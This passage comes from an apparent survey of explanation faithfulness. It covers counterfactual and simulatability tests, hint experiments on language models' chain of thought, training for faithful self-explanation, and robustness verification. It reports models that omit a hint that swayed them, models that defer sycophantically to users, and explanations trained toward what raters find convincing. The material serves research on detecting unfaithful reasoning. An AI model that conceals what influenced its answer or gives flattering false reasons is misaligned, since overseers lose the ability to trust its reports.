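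A trained editor network chose the insertions, trying four candidates at each of four positions, and a second search inserted random adjectives and adverbs. For one network on *e-SNLI*, the two searches together changed the label of 67% of the test inputs. The explanation didn't mention the insertion in 55% of those cases, or 37% of all inputs, which was the highest share among four network designs. The highest share was 52% on ComVE, where the task is to pick the sentence that violates common sense, and 59% on CoS-E. Networks that wrote a reason without being given a label did no better than networks that wrote one to fit a label, which is further evidence that the order of computation does little to guarantee that a reason reflects the decision.

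Atanasova and colleagues concede that an inserted word may act indirectly, by shifting the network's focus to another part of the input. They argue that the explanation should still mention the word, since inserting it changed the label. They also checked 800 cases by hand for explanations that paraphrased the insertion, and found none.

A more serious weakness is that a network can pass by repeating its entire input as the explanation. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, therefore replaced the count of omissions with a correlation:

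score = corr(E, I)

E is 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 otherwise, and I is the total shift in the label probabilities. A network that repeats everything mentions important and unimportant words alike, so the repetition doesn't raise its score. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) proved in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that a network can get a perfect score on the original test even if its mentions carry no information about which words mattered. The expected correlation between E and I for such a network is at most 0.

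Correlation has a drawback of its own, because random insertions rarely change a label. Suppose an explainer mentions 60% of the words that change the label and 20% of those that don't. If half of all insertions change the label, the correlation between mentioning a word and a changed label is 0.41. If only one in twenty does, it drops to 0.21, although the explainer has not changed. Siegel and colleagues' remedy is to plot the first rate against the second, as one would for a medical test, and measure the area under the resulting curve. This explainer scores 0.70 in both cases, and an uninformative one scores 0.5. If a network can write both brief and detailed explanations, each style adds a point to the curve. (They applied these measures to 75 language models and found larger ones more faithful.)

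The original test is still in use. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) makes 20 insertions per input and treats a lower rate of omissions as an improvement. A method could score better on this measure by producing longer explanations.

Atanasova and colleagues' other test turns the explanation into a new input. In one example, a network answered "neutral" and explained that people talking does not mean that they are having a chat. A program then made "People are talking" the premise and "They are having a chat" the hypothesis, and the network answered "entailment". On *e-SNLI*, the label changed in this way for up to 9.7% of test inputs according to the paper's table (14% in its text), or about a quarter of the inputs that the program could rebuild. On ComVE the share reached 40.3%.

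The test assumes that a faithful reason is enough to produce the label without the original input. Results from Wiegreffe and colleagues cast doubt on this. On CoS-E, a network that saw only the answer choices and a human-written reason was right 84.84% of the time, compared with 90.42% for a network that also saw the question. People evidently write reasons for readers who know the question. A recent variant in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) allows for this by accepting "unknown" as an answer. It obtains an answer from the explanation alone, edits the explanation as little as needed to support a different answer, and checks whether the answer changes accordingly.

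### Predicting the output from the reason

An explanation that conveys how a network works should help an observer predict what the network will do, a property researchers call simulatability. A simple accuracy score overstates simulatability because many explanations reveal the label. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimate that human explanations reveal the label about 85% of the time on CoS-E and 97% on e-SNLI.

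Their measure, LAS, first asks whether the observer can name the network's output from the explanation alone. If so, the explanation counts as leaking. For each example, let a be 1 if the observer predicts the output correctly from the input and the explanation, and let b be 1 if the observer does so from the input alone. Then

LAS = ½ · (average of a − b over leaking explanations + average of a − b over the others)

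Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy from 80% to 100%, while the other 10 lower it from 60% to 50%. The overall gain is 17 percentage points, but LAS is 5 because it weights the two groups equally.

Hase and colleagues used a trained T5 network as the observer. The table gives LAS in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

| Source of the explanation | LAS on *e-SNLI* | Observer's accuracy on *e-SNLI* | LAS on CoS-E |
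|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 98.36% | 14.73 ± 3.84 |
| One network, explanation written without the label | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 93.72% | −7.07 ± 3.59 |
| One network, explanation written for its label | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 99.97% | −1.31 ± 4.04 |
| Two networks, explanation written without the label | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 93.87% | 3.76 ± 1.83 |
| Two networks, one explanation for each possible label | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 99.84% | 10.32 ± 3.39 |

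In the last design, one network writes a reason for every possible label, and a second network reads those reasons and chooses a label. This design does about as well as people. The intervals on *e-SNLI* are wide, probably because very few explanations there avoid leaking the label, yet those few make up half the score.

The trained observer is an imperfect substitute for a person. When three of the researchers did its task on 600 examples, their judgements of leakage correlated fairly well with the observer's (0.53), but the scores for individual examples correlated only weakly (0.29). Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations did not follow LAS at all. The best predictor of a high rating was that the explanation revealed the answer.

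A justification can also raise its LAS score with anything that helps to predict the output, whether or not the classifier used it. An observer who reads about red eyes may correctly predict the label "western grebe" even if the classifier relied on the water instead. Discounting leaked labels reduces this problem, but a description that only narrows down the species would still raise the score.

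### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness, because faithfulness concerns a process inside the network and the tests mostly edit inputs and compare outputs. A network could compute its answers and explanations along separate pathways, without even sharing weights, and the two could still be consistent. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore call the tests measures of self-consistency, which they consider necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. It may not be necessary either, since faithful reports of erratic decisions would contradict each other.

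They also ran eight existing tests on 11 language models. For one model on *e-SNLI*, between 1% and 65% of explanations passed, depending on the test. Part of that spread is expected, because some tests examine reasons written before the answer and others examine reasons written after it. But GPT-2, an older and weaker model, passed some tests nearly 100% of the time and others almost never, largely because its outputs hardly change in response to edits.

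Parcalabescu and Frank's alternative, CC-SHAP, needs no specially edited inputs. It hides random subsets of the input words to estimate how much each word contributes to the answer, does the same for the explanation, and compares the two sets of contributions on a scale from −1 to 1. The method resembles Wiegreffe and colleagues' masking test, and Parcalabescu and Frank concede that it too measures self-consistency.

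One reply is to test only whether an explanation conveys the factors responsible for a decision, as Siegel and colleagues do. If the claim is that a certain word mattered, changing the word tests this directly, whatever the network does internally. This seems right for claims about inputs, but it does not help with claims about intermediate steps. Siegel and colleagues also examine Parcalabescu and Frank's suggestion that label probabilities make such tests more informative. A version that records only whether the label changed accounted for 92% of the variation in the original correlation scores, so the probabilities add little.

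Other researchers alter the network itself. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) takes a step from a language model's written reasoning, trains the model to forget it, and checks whether the model then gives a different answer when it writes no reasoning. A change suggests that the model's weights encode the stated step and that the answer relies on it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that the test applies only if the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, and that a whole chain of reasoning counts as faithful if a single step passes. Forgetting one step could also damage unrelated knowledge, so the training penalizes changes to other text. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) uses this test alongside ones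 that change only the text.

Researchers can also check the tests themselves by creating cases where the right answer is known. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) withheld most of the input from the explanation generator, so that its explanations were bound to be poor. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, altered facts that a language model relies on, mostly by stating a false fact in its prompt. In one version of the model, the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and in another she is a lawyer. Both versions should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but the explanation that fits one is unfaithful for the other. A good test should score the faithful explanation higher, which guessing would do half the time.

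Zaman and Srivastava found that no test beat guessing on all four tasks with both of their models. On the same analogy task, CC-SHAP rated the faithful explanation higher in 34.5% of cases for one model and 89.8% for the other, although the alterations worked least reliably on that task. The inserted-word test scored 0 throughout and simulatability never exceeded 7.7%, but these figures make the tests look worse than they are, because a yes-or-no test usually gives both explanations the same result and a tie counts as a failure. Graded versions of four other tests did far better than their yes-or-no versions, in one case rising from 0.8% to 82.4%.

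He, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a similar check on image classifiers in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*. They trained the classifiers to respond to a planted pattern and checked whether post hoc importance scores shifted towards the pattern as the classifiers learned it. They planted the pattern so that they would know the right answer, because simple deletion tests had proved unreliable. In one example, deleting random words lowered a network's confidence by 88%, while deleting the words that two explanation methods had marked as important lowered it by only 72%. One could test the bird network the same way by training its classifier to rely on water and seeing whether the sentences ever mention water.

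### What a passed test means for one decision

Suppose an engineer tests the earlier justification, "stop sign, because it is a red octagon", by recolouring the octagon blue. The label changes, and the new justification mentions the blue. The engineer can conclude that the colour affected the label in this test and that the justification changed to match. The engineer can't conclude that a red octagon is enough for the label, because the test changed only the colour, and other parts of the scene, such as the pole, may also have mattered.

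Most published results are rates over many inputs, which support a weaker conclusion about any single case. If 100 randomly chosen decisions all pass a test, the true failure rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. That is a reason to trust the justification of the next decision if the next image comes from the same source and the test can detect the failures that matter. It does not protect against an attacker, who chooses images deliberately and needs only one that fails.

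## Language models that explain their own classifications

Most of the networks described so far learned to give reasons from examples that researchers had collected for one task. A general-purpose language model can give reasons without such examples. A user can describe a patient, ask whether the patient has heart disease and why, and receive a label and a reason in one piece of text, although nobody trained the model on explained heart diagnoses.

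Such a model has no separate part for writing explanations. The same weights produce every word, and the model computes each word from the prompt and the words it has already written. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, represent the process with two functions:

Y = f(X, U_Y) and Z = g(X, Y, U_Z)

Here X is the prompt, Y is the label and Z is the explanation. The U terms stand for everything else that affects the outputs, including tendencies left over from training. The explanation depends on the label, as it did in the bird network, but the formulas don't require it to reflect what determined the label. The model can reuse activations from the decision while it writes the explanation, so a faithful report is possible, but ordinary training doesn't require one.

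Pretraining makes a model good at continuing text that people wrote, so it learns which reasons people usually give for a label. Developers then reward it for answers that people prefer, often using a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Neither stage compares an explanation with the decision it is supposed to explain. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) lists sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, as one reason to doubt self-explanations. The paper also points out that a model can give different labels and explanations for the same prompt, so a single run proves little. It adds that asking for an explanation can lower accuracy.

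### Hints that sway the answer

The best-known test of whether models explain their answers faithfully uses planted hints. An experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with an extra line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model switches its answer to B, the hint caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Hase and Potts's summary in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the models interpreted the evidence in the prompt selectively, so that their written reasoning reached a conclusion that seemed fixed in advance. The reasoning left out the features that had influenced the answer.

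Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering, seem to be better at reporting what influenced their answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested models on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for the same company's non-reasoning model.

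Chen, Benton and colleagues ran a similar test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), and *Lie to Me* (2026) compares its results with theirs. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 39% of the time in the earlier study and 74.8% in the later one. *Lie to Me* gives three likely causes for the gap: its hints were more explicit, the company may have updated the model in the meantime, and the language model that judged the reasoning accepted a broader range of statements as acknowledgment. A single rate therefore means little without the wording of the hints and the judge's criteria. Even at the higher rate, about a quarter of the swayed answers came without any acknowledgment of the hint.

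Which text one reads also matters, since a reasoning model writes a long working text before its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) checked both texts for mentions of the hint in 10,506 cases where it had influenced the answer.

| Working text | Final answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| mentions hint | mentions hint | 32.4% |
| mentions hint | omits hint | 55.4% |
| omits hint | mentions hint | 0.5% |
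| omits hint | omits hint | 11.8% |

Someone who reads only the final answer would therefore miss the hint in about two thirds of these cases. The hint appears much more often in the working text, at 88%, but the study measured this by searching for keywords. Working text can repeat a hint, or even dismiss it, without showing that it influenced the answer, so some of the texts counted in the 88% probably reveal no more about the hint's influence than the final answers do.

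*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that changed its answer. For example, a hint might lead a model to write an argument for answer B that it would not have written otherwise, and that argument might then lead it to choose B. The written argument would be a real part of the process but an incomplete account of it, because a reader could not learn from it that the model would have answered differently without the hint.

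### Explanations that help predict other answers

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) objects to hint tests for a different reason. The tests only work when hints change a model's answers. As models improve, hints change fewer answers, and eventually too few cases are left to grade. Mayne and colleagues instead ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with a similar input.

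They started from seven tables of data, on subjects such as heart disease, breast cancer, income and moral dilemmas, and turned each row into a short description. Each of 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave one of two labels to each description and explained its choice. The researchers then picked a second row that differed from the first in at most two features. Five other language models predicted how the original model would label this second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the normalized simulatability gain:

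NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where A is the predictors' accuracy. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 30% of the errors and NSG is 0.3. The predictors see the original label both times, so an explanation can't score merely by giving the label away, which was the flaw that LAS had to correct for.

Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to an NSG of 11% to 36.5%. The average NSG was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the models are inconsistent. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always named the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% achieved with explanations.

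Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them. In the income task, this happened more often when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues infer that the misleading explanations come mostly from the models' trouble putting complicated criteria into words, and less from hiding social bias.

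One experiment tested whether a model has any advantage in explaining itself by replacing its explanations with those that models from other families gave after choosing the same label.

| Model family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

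In every family, a model's own explanations had more predictive value than another model's, by more than chance would explain. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning information about a model that is available to the model but not to an outside observer. The more striking result may be that between 88% and 95% of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model that had no access to the decision. Most of the predictive value therefore seems to come from reasons that any capable model would give for the label, and only a small part from anything specific to the model that made the decision.

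Other studies with different designs also support the positive case. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had both people and language models predict the answers to follow-up questions, and Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to make the smallest edit to a text that would change their own label for it. Such an explanation is easy to check by giving the edited text back to the model. Larger models were substantially more likely to succeed, but Kalyvas and colleagues advise testing the reliability of these explanations in each case.

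### Why the results conflict

Both groups of findings can be true of the same model. Suppose a user describes a patient and adds "I think he's healthy", and the model answers "no heart disease" because of that remark. Its explanation cites normal blood pressure and a normal ECG. If those features also affect the model's answers, the explanation will help predict how the model labels similar patients, and will do well on the test by Mayne and colleagues. But it will fail a hint test because it omits the remark that led to this answer.

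The tests also sample different explanations. A hint test counts only the cases where the hint changed the answer, and people rarely cite factors like hints as reasons. Human-written text often justifies a diagnosis by chest pain, but very rarely by a wish to agree with the person asking. The prediction test varies features that a sensible explanation would mention anyway, so a model that decides sensibly and explains itself in the usual way will score well on average.

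Model size illustrates how much depends on the measure. In the Qwen 3 family, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations became steadily more useful for prediction as models grew. Hase and Potts tested the same family with hints. They had a second language model, the monitor, read the reasoning and judge whether the hint had swayed the answer, and scored it by the G-mean:

G = √(TPR · (1 − FPR))

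TPR is the share of swayed answers that the monitor catches, and FPR is the share of unaffected answers that it wrongly flags. A model with 4 billion weights and one with 235 billion both scored 35%. The larger model presumably gives better reasons in general, but its reasoning did not make a hint's influence any easier to detect.

People can learn something about what a model usually responds to from its explanations, but the average result is little help in ruling out an improper influence on one answer. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not provide enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

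### Training against a known ground truth

If ordinary training doesn't require explanations to be faithful, a developer can add training that does. This is difficult because the developer has to find out what a correct explanation would be. Researchers have done so either by building a known rule into the model or by changing its inputs to see which changes affect its output.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, put in a rule. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one five random weights between −100 and 100 for attributes like ceiling height. The decision-maker always picks the option with the larger value of

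Σᵢ ωᵢ · oᵢ

where ωᵢ is the weight of attribute i and oᵢ is the option's value on it. The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without ever showing them the weights. They then estimated the weights each model was actually using from 5,000 new choices, and separately asked the model to state its weights. Stated and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, which had not learned these preferences, gave answers that correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense doesn't explain the result.

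Training on correct reports for half of the decision-makers raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved reports of preferences that nobody had instilled. For 100 new characters, whose tastes the models had to imagine, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues tested only choices between two options with five attributes. They also leave open whether the models introspect, since a model that learns a preference may also learn to describe it correctly.

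Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used experiments on the model to establish the ground truth. In one task, they asked Qwen3-8B exam questions with a hint, then removed the hint and recorded whether and how the answer changed. They then trained a copy of the model to predict these outcomes. Before training, the model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had balanced the questions so that about half of the answers did change. It predicted the full outcome correctly in 8.9% of cases before training and 83.4% after. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 58.1% with the same training data about Qwen, which Li and colleagues regard as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own computations. They found the same pattern when they replaced activations inside the network instead of removing a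 hint. In that experiment, the model itself reached 64.0% and the other model 54.1%.

In this design, the copy learns to describe the original model, but training may change how the copy itself would answer. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether a trained model describes the original model's behavior or its own. Suppose the original changes its answer when the hint is removed, so the training data contain the statement "my answer would change". If the trained model now gives the same answer with and without the hint, that statement is false for the trained model.

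Guo and colleagues trained with the loss

L = L_explanation + λ · L_drift

where the second term penalises changes in the model's ordinary answers. With this penalty, the explanations matched the model's own current behaviour better than the behaviour they had been trained on. Where the two differed, they agreed with current behaviour in 79% of cases for exam hints, 82% for judgements of personal conflicts and 63% for refusals of requests. Without the penalty, the effect reversed. It seems to depend on the training explanations remaining mostly true of the model as it changes, since in one experiment it appeared only when at least about 70% of them were.

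The ability extended to similar new behaviour. While Guo and colleagues were training a model to explain the effect of hints on exam questions, they also taught it answers to nonsense questions, without explanations. The model correctly stated what removing the hint would do for 90.5% of those nonsense questions and 79.8% of unseen ones. But they trained and tested each model on only one narrow type of cue.

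Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tried to broaden the training data. Their program looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses to real users, then edits the prompt and measures the effect over many runs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. After the program renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, which suggests the names caused the error.

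Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit to their input would change their behaviour. Both improved on new cases, on prompts from a different source, and on planted hints, which their training had not included. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw only the transcript. A model trained on data about another model predicted that model's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. This contradicts Li and colleagues' evidence for privileged access. It suggests that the training gave the models a good theory of how a model behaves. An explanation based on such a theory can be faithful about the role of inputs without coming from introspection.

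### Training the explanation itself

Someone has to think of an edit before asking a yes-or-no question about it. An explanation is more useful if it includes the deciding factor even when nobody has asked about that factor.

Cheah and colleagues inserted a random word or a hint into a prompt and recorded whether the model's label changed. When they trained models to state whether the insertion had mattered, the models became much better at answering this question, but their ordinary explanations still failed to mention influential insertions. The researchers then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if the explanation mentioned an influential insertion or omitted an irrelevant one, and 0 otherwise. The insertion was influential in half of the examples, so a model that always or never mentioned it would earn the reward only half the time.

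For inserted words, the correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. For hints, the reported correlations are 0.664 and 0.607, but the same two numbers appear for the yes-or-no training, so one pair may be a copying error. The improvement carried over to new datasets but hardly to new kinds of insertion. Llama trained on random words reached 0.178 on hints, but Llama trained on hints showed no such transfer to words, and neither did Qwen in either direction. The explanations also became shorter, which lowers the risk of a wrong mention but gives the reader less context. Cheah and colleagues warn that they determined only once, before training, which insertions mattered, so part of the gain may come from the models' decisions shifting to match those earlier measurements.

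Hase and Potts reward a model for reasoning that lets another model predict its answer to a changed version of the question. If the prediction fails, the model being trained gets up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning so that it explicitly states the hint's influence. Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely. On the sentence pairs that *e-SNLI* is based on, the share of answers swayed by the hint that a monitor could identify from the reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

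In one example, a user tells a story about a woman who ate the donut her husband was saving, asks whether this was morally unacceptable, and says they think it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion in its reasoning, but justified the answer "no" by calling the act minor and gave no sign that the opinion had swayed it. The training rewards the model for disclosing such influence but does not remove the influence. Afterwards, the model still answered "no", but wrote that it would otherwise have answered "yes" and was adjusting its response to the user's view.

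This ability carried over to hints and datasets that the models had not seen in training. But it barely extended to hints against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. The G-mean for these hints rose from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer. When Hase and Potts replaced hints with more general changes to the question, the training improved predictions by only about 2 percentage points. On two of four datasets, even that gain came from answers that had become easier to predict without the reasoning.

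Training may not be the only way to get models to admit that they used a hint. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen and Cox, 2026) describes adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations while it runs. In three models, this reduced how often they used hints without acknowledging them, while how often they used hints overall stayed roughly the same.

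### Rewards for how an explanation looks

All of these methods run the model on a changed input, which makes the reward depend on whether the explanation is faithful. If a rater or reward model is given only the question, the label and the explanation, a true explanation and an equally well-written false one earn the same score, so training will favour whatever raters find convincing. When the model's real reason is unflattering, such as deference to the user, a false explanation that looks better can score higher than the true one.

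There is some evidence that this happens. An experiment by Chua and Evans suggests that using reward models makes responses less faithful, which may help explain why non-reasoning models so rarely mention hints. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) treat the problem as reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Their remedy uses estimates of what caused the decision. People's ratings of explanations are a poor guide even to how useful the explanations are. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which people's trust in explanations and preferences among them did not predict how well they performed on the same decision tasks.

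Training models to imitate good explanations carries a similar risk. Karvonen and colleagues also trained their models on full explanations that an investigating model had written based on its experiments. The models learned the style of these explanations more reliably than their accuracy. The larger model's accuracy at attributing its answers to hints rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. On other behaviour, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

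Using a faithfulness test as the reward is safer, but if the test rewards something other than faithfulness, the model will learn that too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a method that samples several pieces of reasoning for each question, scores them with a chosen test, and trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring piece to the lowest.

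Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. The model chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve despite that principle. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. A rater who saw only the first dilemma could not have noticed the inconsistency, and would have had good reason to reward the explanation because it is clear and cites a respectable principle.

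## Safety of a decision as invariance of the label

Changing a single input exposed the inconsistency in GPT-5.2's answers about the swerving car, but tests of this kind cover only the inputs that somebody thinks to try. The safety condition of Huang and colleagues applies to every input in a stated region.

### The definition

Let N(x) be the label that the network N gives to an input x, and let η be a region, meaning a set of inputs that contains x. The network is safe at x for η if

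N(y) = N(x) for every y in η

The usual region contains every input within a distance d of x:

η = {y : ‖y − x‖ ≤ d}

Its shape depends on the measure of distance. Huang and colleagues mostly use the Euclidean distance or the sum of the changes to all the pixels. Most current work uses the largest change to any single value. If d is 2/255 on that measure and colour values run from 0 to 1, every value in the image may change at once by up to two of the 255 steps in which image files usually store colour, which a person would hardly notice.

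The user chooses the region, and is supposed to pick one in which a person would give every image the same label. Huang and colleagues state this as an assumption, which no program can check.

The user also chooses a family of manipulations, which turn one image into a slightly different one. Huang and colleagues mention scratches, changes of camera angle and the replacement of a feature. Their experiments use simpler manipulations, which add a fixed amount to some of the numbers in a layer or subtract it from them. A search uses the manipulations to move through the region where the label has to stay the same.

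Safety in this sense is a property of one decision, while accuracy is an average over many images, so a network can be highly accurate even if most of its decisions are unsafe. The digit network in the paper labels more than 99% of images correctly, yet the researchers could change its label for nearly all of the digits they tried.

### Searching the whole region

A region of real-valued images has infinitely many points, so checking every image requires first making the region finite. Pixels take whole-number values from 0 to 255, so one unit is a natural smallest step. Even then, there are far too many images to check one by one. If each of the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10³⁷⁴.

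Huang and colleagues therefore take larger steps. Their search applies every manipulation to x, then to each result, and continues along each path until it leaves the region. The two end points of each step are opposite corners of a box, and the boxes together must cover the region. If every point the search visits has the same label as x, the network is safe with respect to those manipulations.

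Two theorems connect this finite search to the definition. By Theorem 1, if the network is safe throughout the region, the search will find no label change, whatever the manipulations, so there are no false alarms. By Theorem 2, if the manipulations are minimal and the search finds no label change, the network is safe throughout the region. A manipulation is minimal if it cannot be split into two smaller ones that meet at a point whose label differs from the labels at both ends. Checking the two ends of a minimal manipulation is therefore enough, but with other manipulations the search can miss adversarial examples between the ends.

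A verifier is called sound if its proofs of invariance are always correct, and complete if it always produces either a proof or an adversarial example. Huang and colleagues describe minimality as the condition for completeness because they think of their method as a search that should find every adversarial example. The soundness of a proof depends on the same condition. This is the method's weak point, because they acknowledge that checking whether a given set of manipulations is minimal is intractable for a deep network, and shrinking every step to a single unit would again mean checking 10³⁷⁴ images.

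To get around this, the program repeats the search inside the network. The first layer turns each image into a list of activations, so a region of images has a counterpart among the activations, and so does each manipulation. The program picks a region in the next layer that covers the old one when mapped back. It also picks steps small enough that a series of them reproduces each old step, so the search becomes finer with each layer. A third theorem guarantees that if the search finds no label change in the deeper layer, the old steps would have found none in the layer before.

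Huang and colleagues rely heavily on a constraint solver called Z3, a program that takes a set of equations and inequalities and either finds values that satisfy all of them or establishes that none exist. They use it to choose suitable regions and steps. When a changed activation leads to a different label, they also use it to look for an image that would produce that activation. If there is no such image, they discard the activation.

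The program uses several shortcuts to make the search practical. Matching the steps between layers exactly made them so small that the search took too long, so the program matches them approximately. It also divides the region into features and treats them as independent. For ten features with five dimensions each, this replaces one search of size 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵, with ten of size 2⁵, or 320 in all. It also manipulates only some of the neurons, generally those whose activations are furthest from the layer's average. These shortcuts weaken a verdict of "safe", because the theorems assume exact refinement and cover only the dimensions searched.

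### What the early searches found

The clearest demonstration uses a small network that classifies points in a plane as lying above or below a curve. Huang and colleagues chose the square extending one unit in each direction from the point (3.59, 1.11). The program first checked that point and eight neighbours one step away. All nine had the same label, although part of the square had the other one. The program then selected two of the 20 neurons in the first hidden layer and varied their activations in steps that were finer when mapped back to the plane. One of these steps landed on a point with the other label.

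The steps in the input layer were evidently not minimal, so the example shows why Theorem 2 needs its assumption. The network is more than 99% accurate, and the label may change simply because the curve runs through the square. If so, the points in the region do not share one true label, and the problem is the user's choice of region rather than the network.

On handwritten digits, the program began its search in the first hidden layer and could change up to 150 of that layer's 21,632 neurons. For most digits, it found a label change after altering fewer than 100 neurons. With a limit of 40, it could search the entire network, find no label change, and report that the network was safe. How much such a report shows about safety depends heavily on the limit. In a separate comparison on 500 digits, where the program followed a single path for each image, it found adversarial examples for 52.3%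 of the digits when it could change 75 neurons and for 98% when it could change 450.

The same comparison included an older attack with no guarantee. It succeeded on 99% of the digits, with smaller changes on average. The new method's theoretical advantage was that it could rule out adversarial examples, but it cannot do so in single-path mode.

The largest network in the paper, VGG16, classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection and has 138 million weights. Its second layer has 3,211,264 neurons, and the search covered at most 20,000 of them, or 0.6%. The network relabeled one photograph of a street sign as a "bird house" after changes to 6,346 neurons. For another photograph, the program found no adversarial example within its limit, but this does not prove that none exists.

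A search over many paths made the network classify the stop sign as a speed limit of 30, and also easily made it classify a "go right" sign as "go straight". The method found errors in every network that the researchers tried, but it could prove their absence only for small regions or small parts of the network.

### Bounds instead of points

Current verifiers use bound propagation instead of checking a region point by point. For each neuron, they compute a range that is certain to contain its value for every input in the region, and they use the ranges in one layer to compute those in the next. At the last layer, they compute a lower bound on the margin, which is the score of the current label minus the score of a rival. If this bound is above zero for every rival, no input in the region can change the label.

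A single neuron is enough to show how this works and where it goes wrong. Suppose that one input value may change by x, which lies anywhere between −1 and 1. A ReLU, the most common kind of neuron in these networks, lets positive numbers through and turns negative ones into 0, so it computes a = max(0, x). Let the margin of "stop sign" over "speed limit 30" be

m = a − 0.5x + 0.2

The simplest method bounds each term separately. The neuron's output a lies between 0 and 1, and −0.5x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the margin is at least 0 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't show whether the label can change. The bound is lower than the true minimum because it combines a = 0 with x = 1, which can't occur together.

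A better method keeps track of how a depends on x. For any slope α between 0 and 1, the line αx never rises above max(0, x), so

m ≥ (α − 0.5)x + 0.2

With α = 0 or α = 1 the lowest value is again −0.3. But with α = 0.5 the x drops out and the margin is at least 0.2, which proves invariance against this rival. (If the margin contained −a, the verifier would need an upper bound on a, and would use the line 0.5x + 0.5.) The program α,β-CROWN, which won the verification contest in 2025 and 2026, adjusts the slopes of all the neurons in this way. It computes gradients, as in training, but uses them to adjust the slopes while the weights stay fixed.

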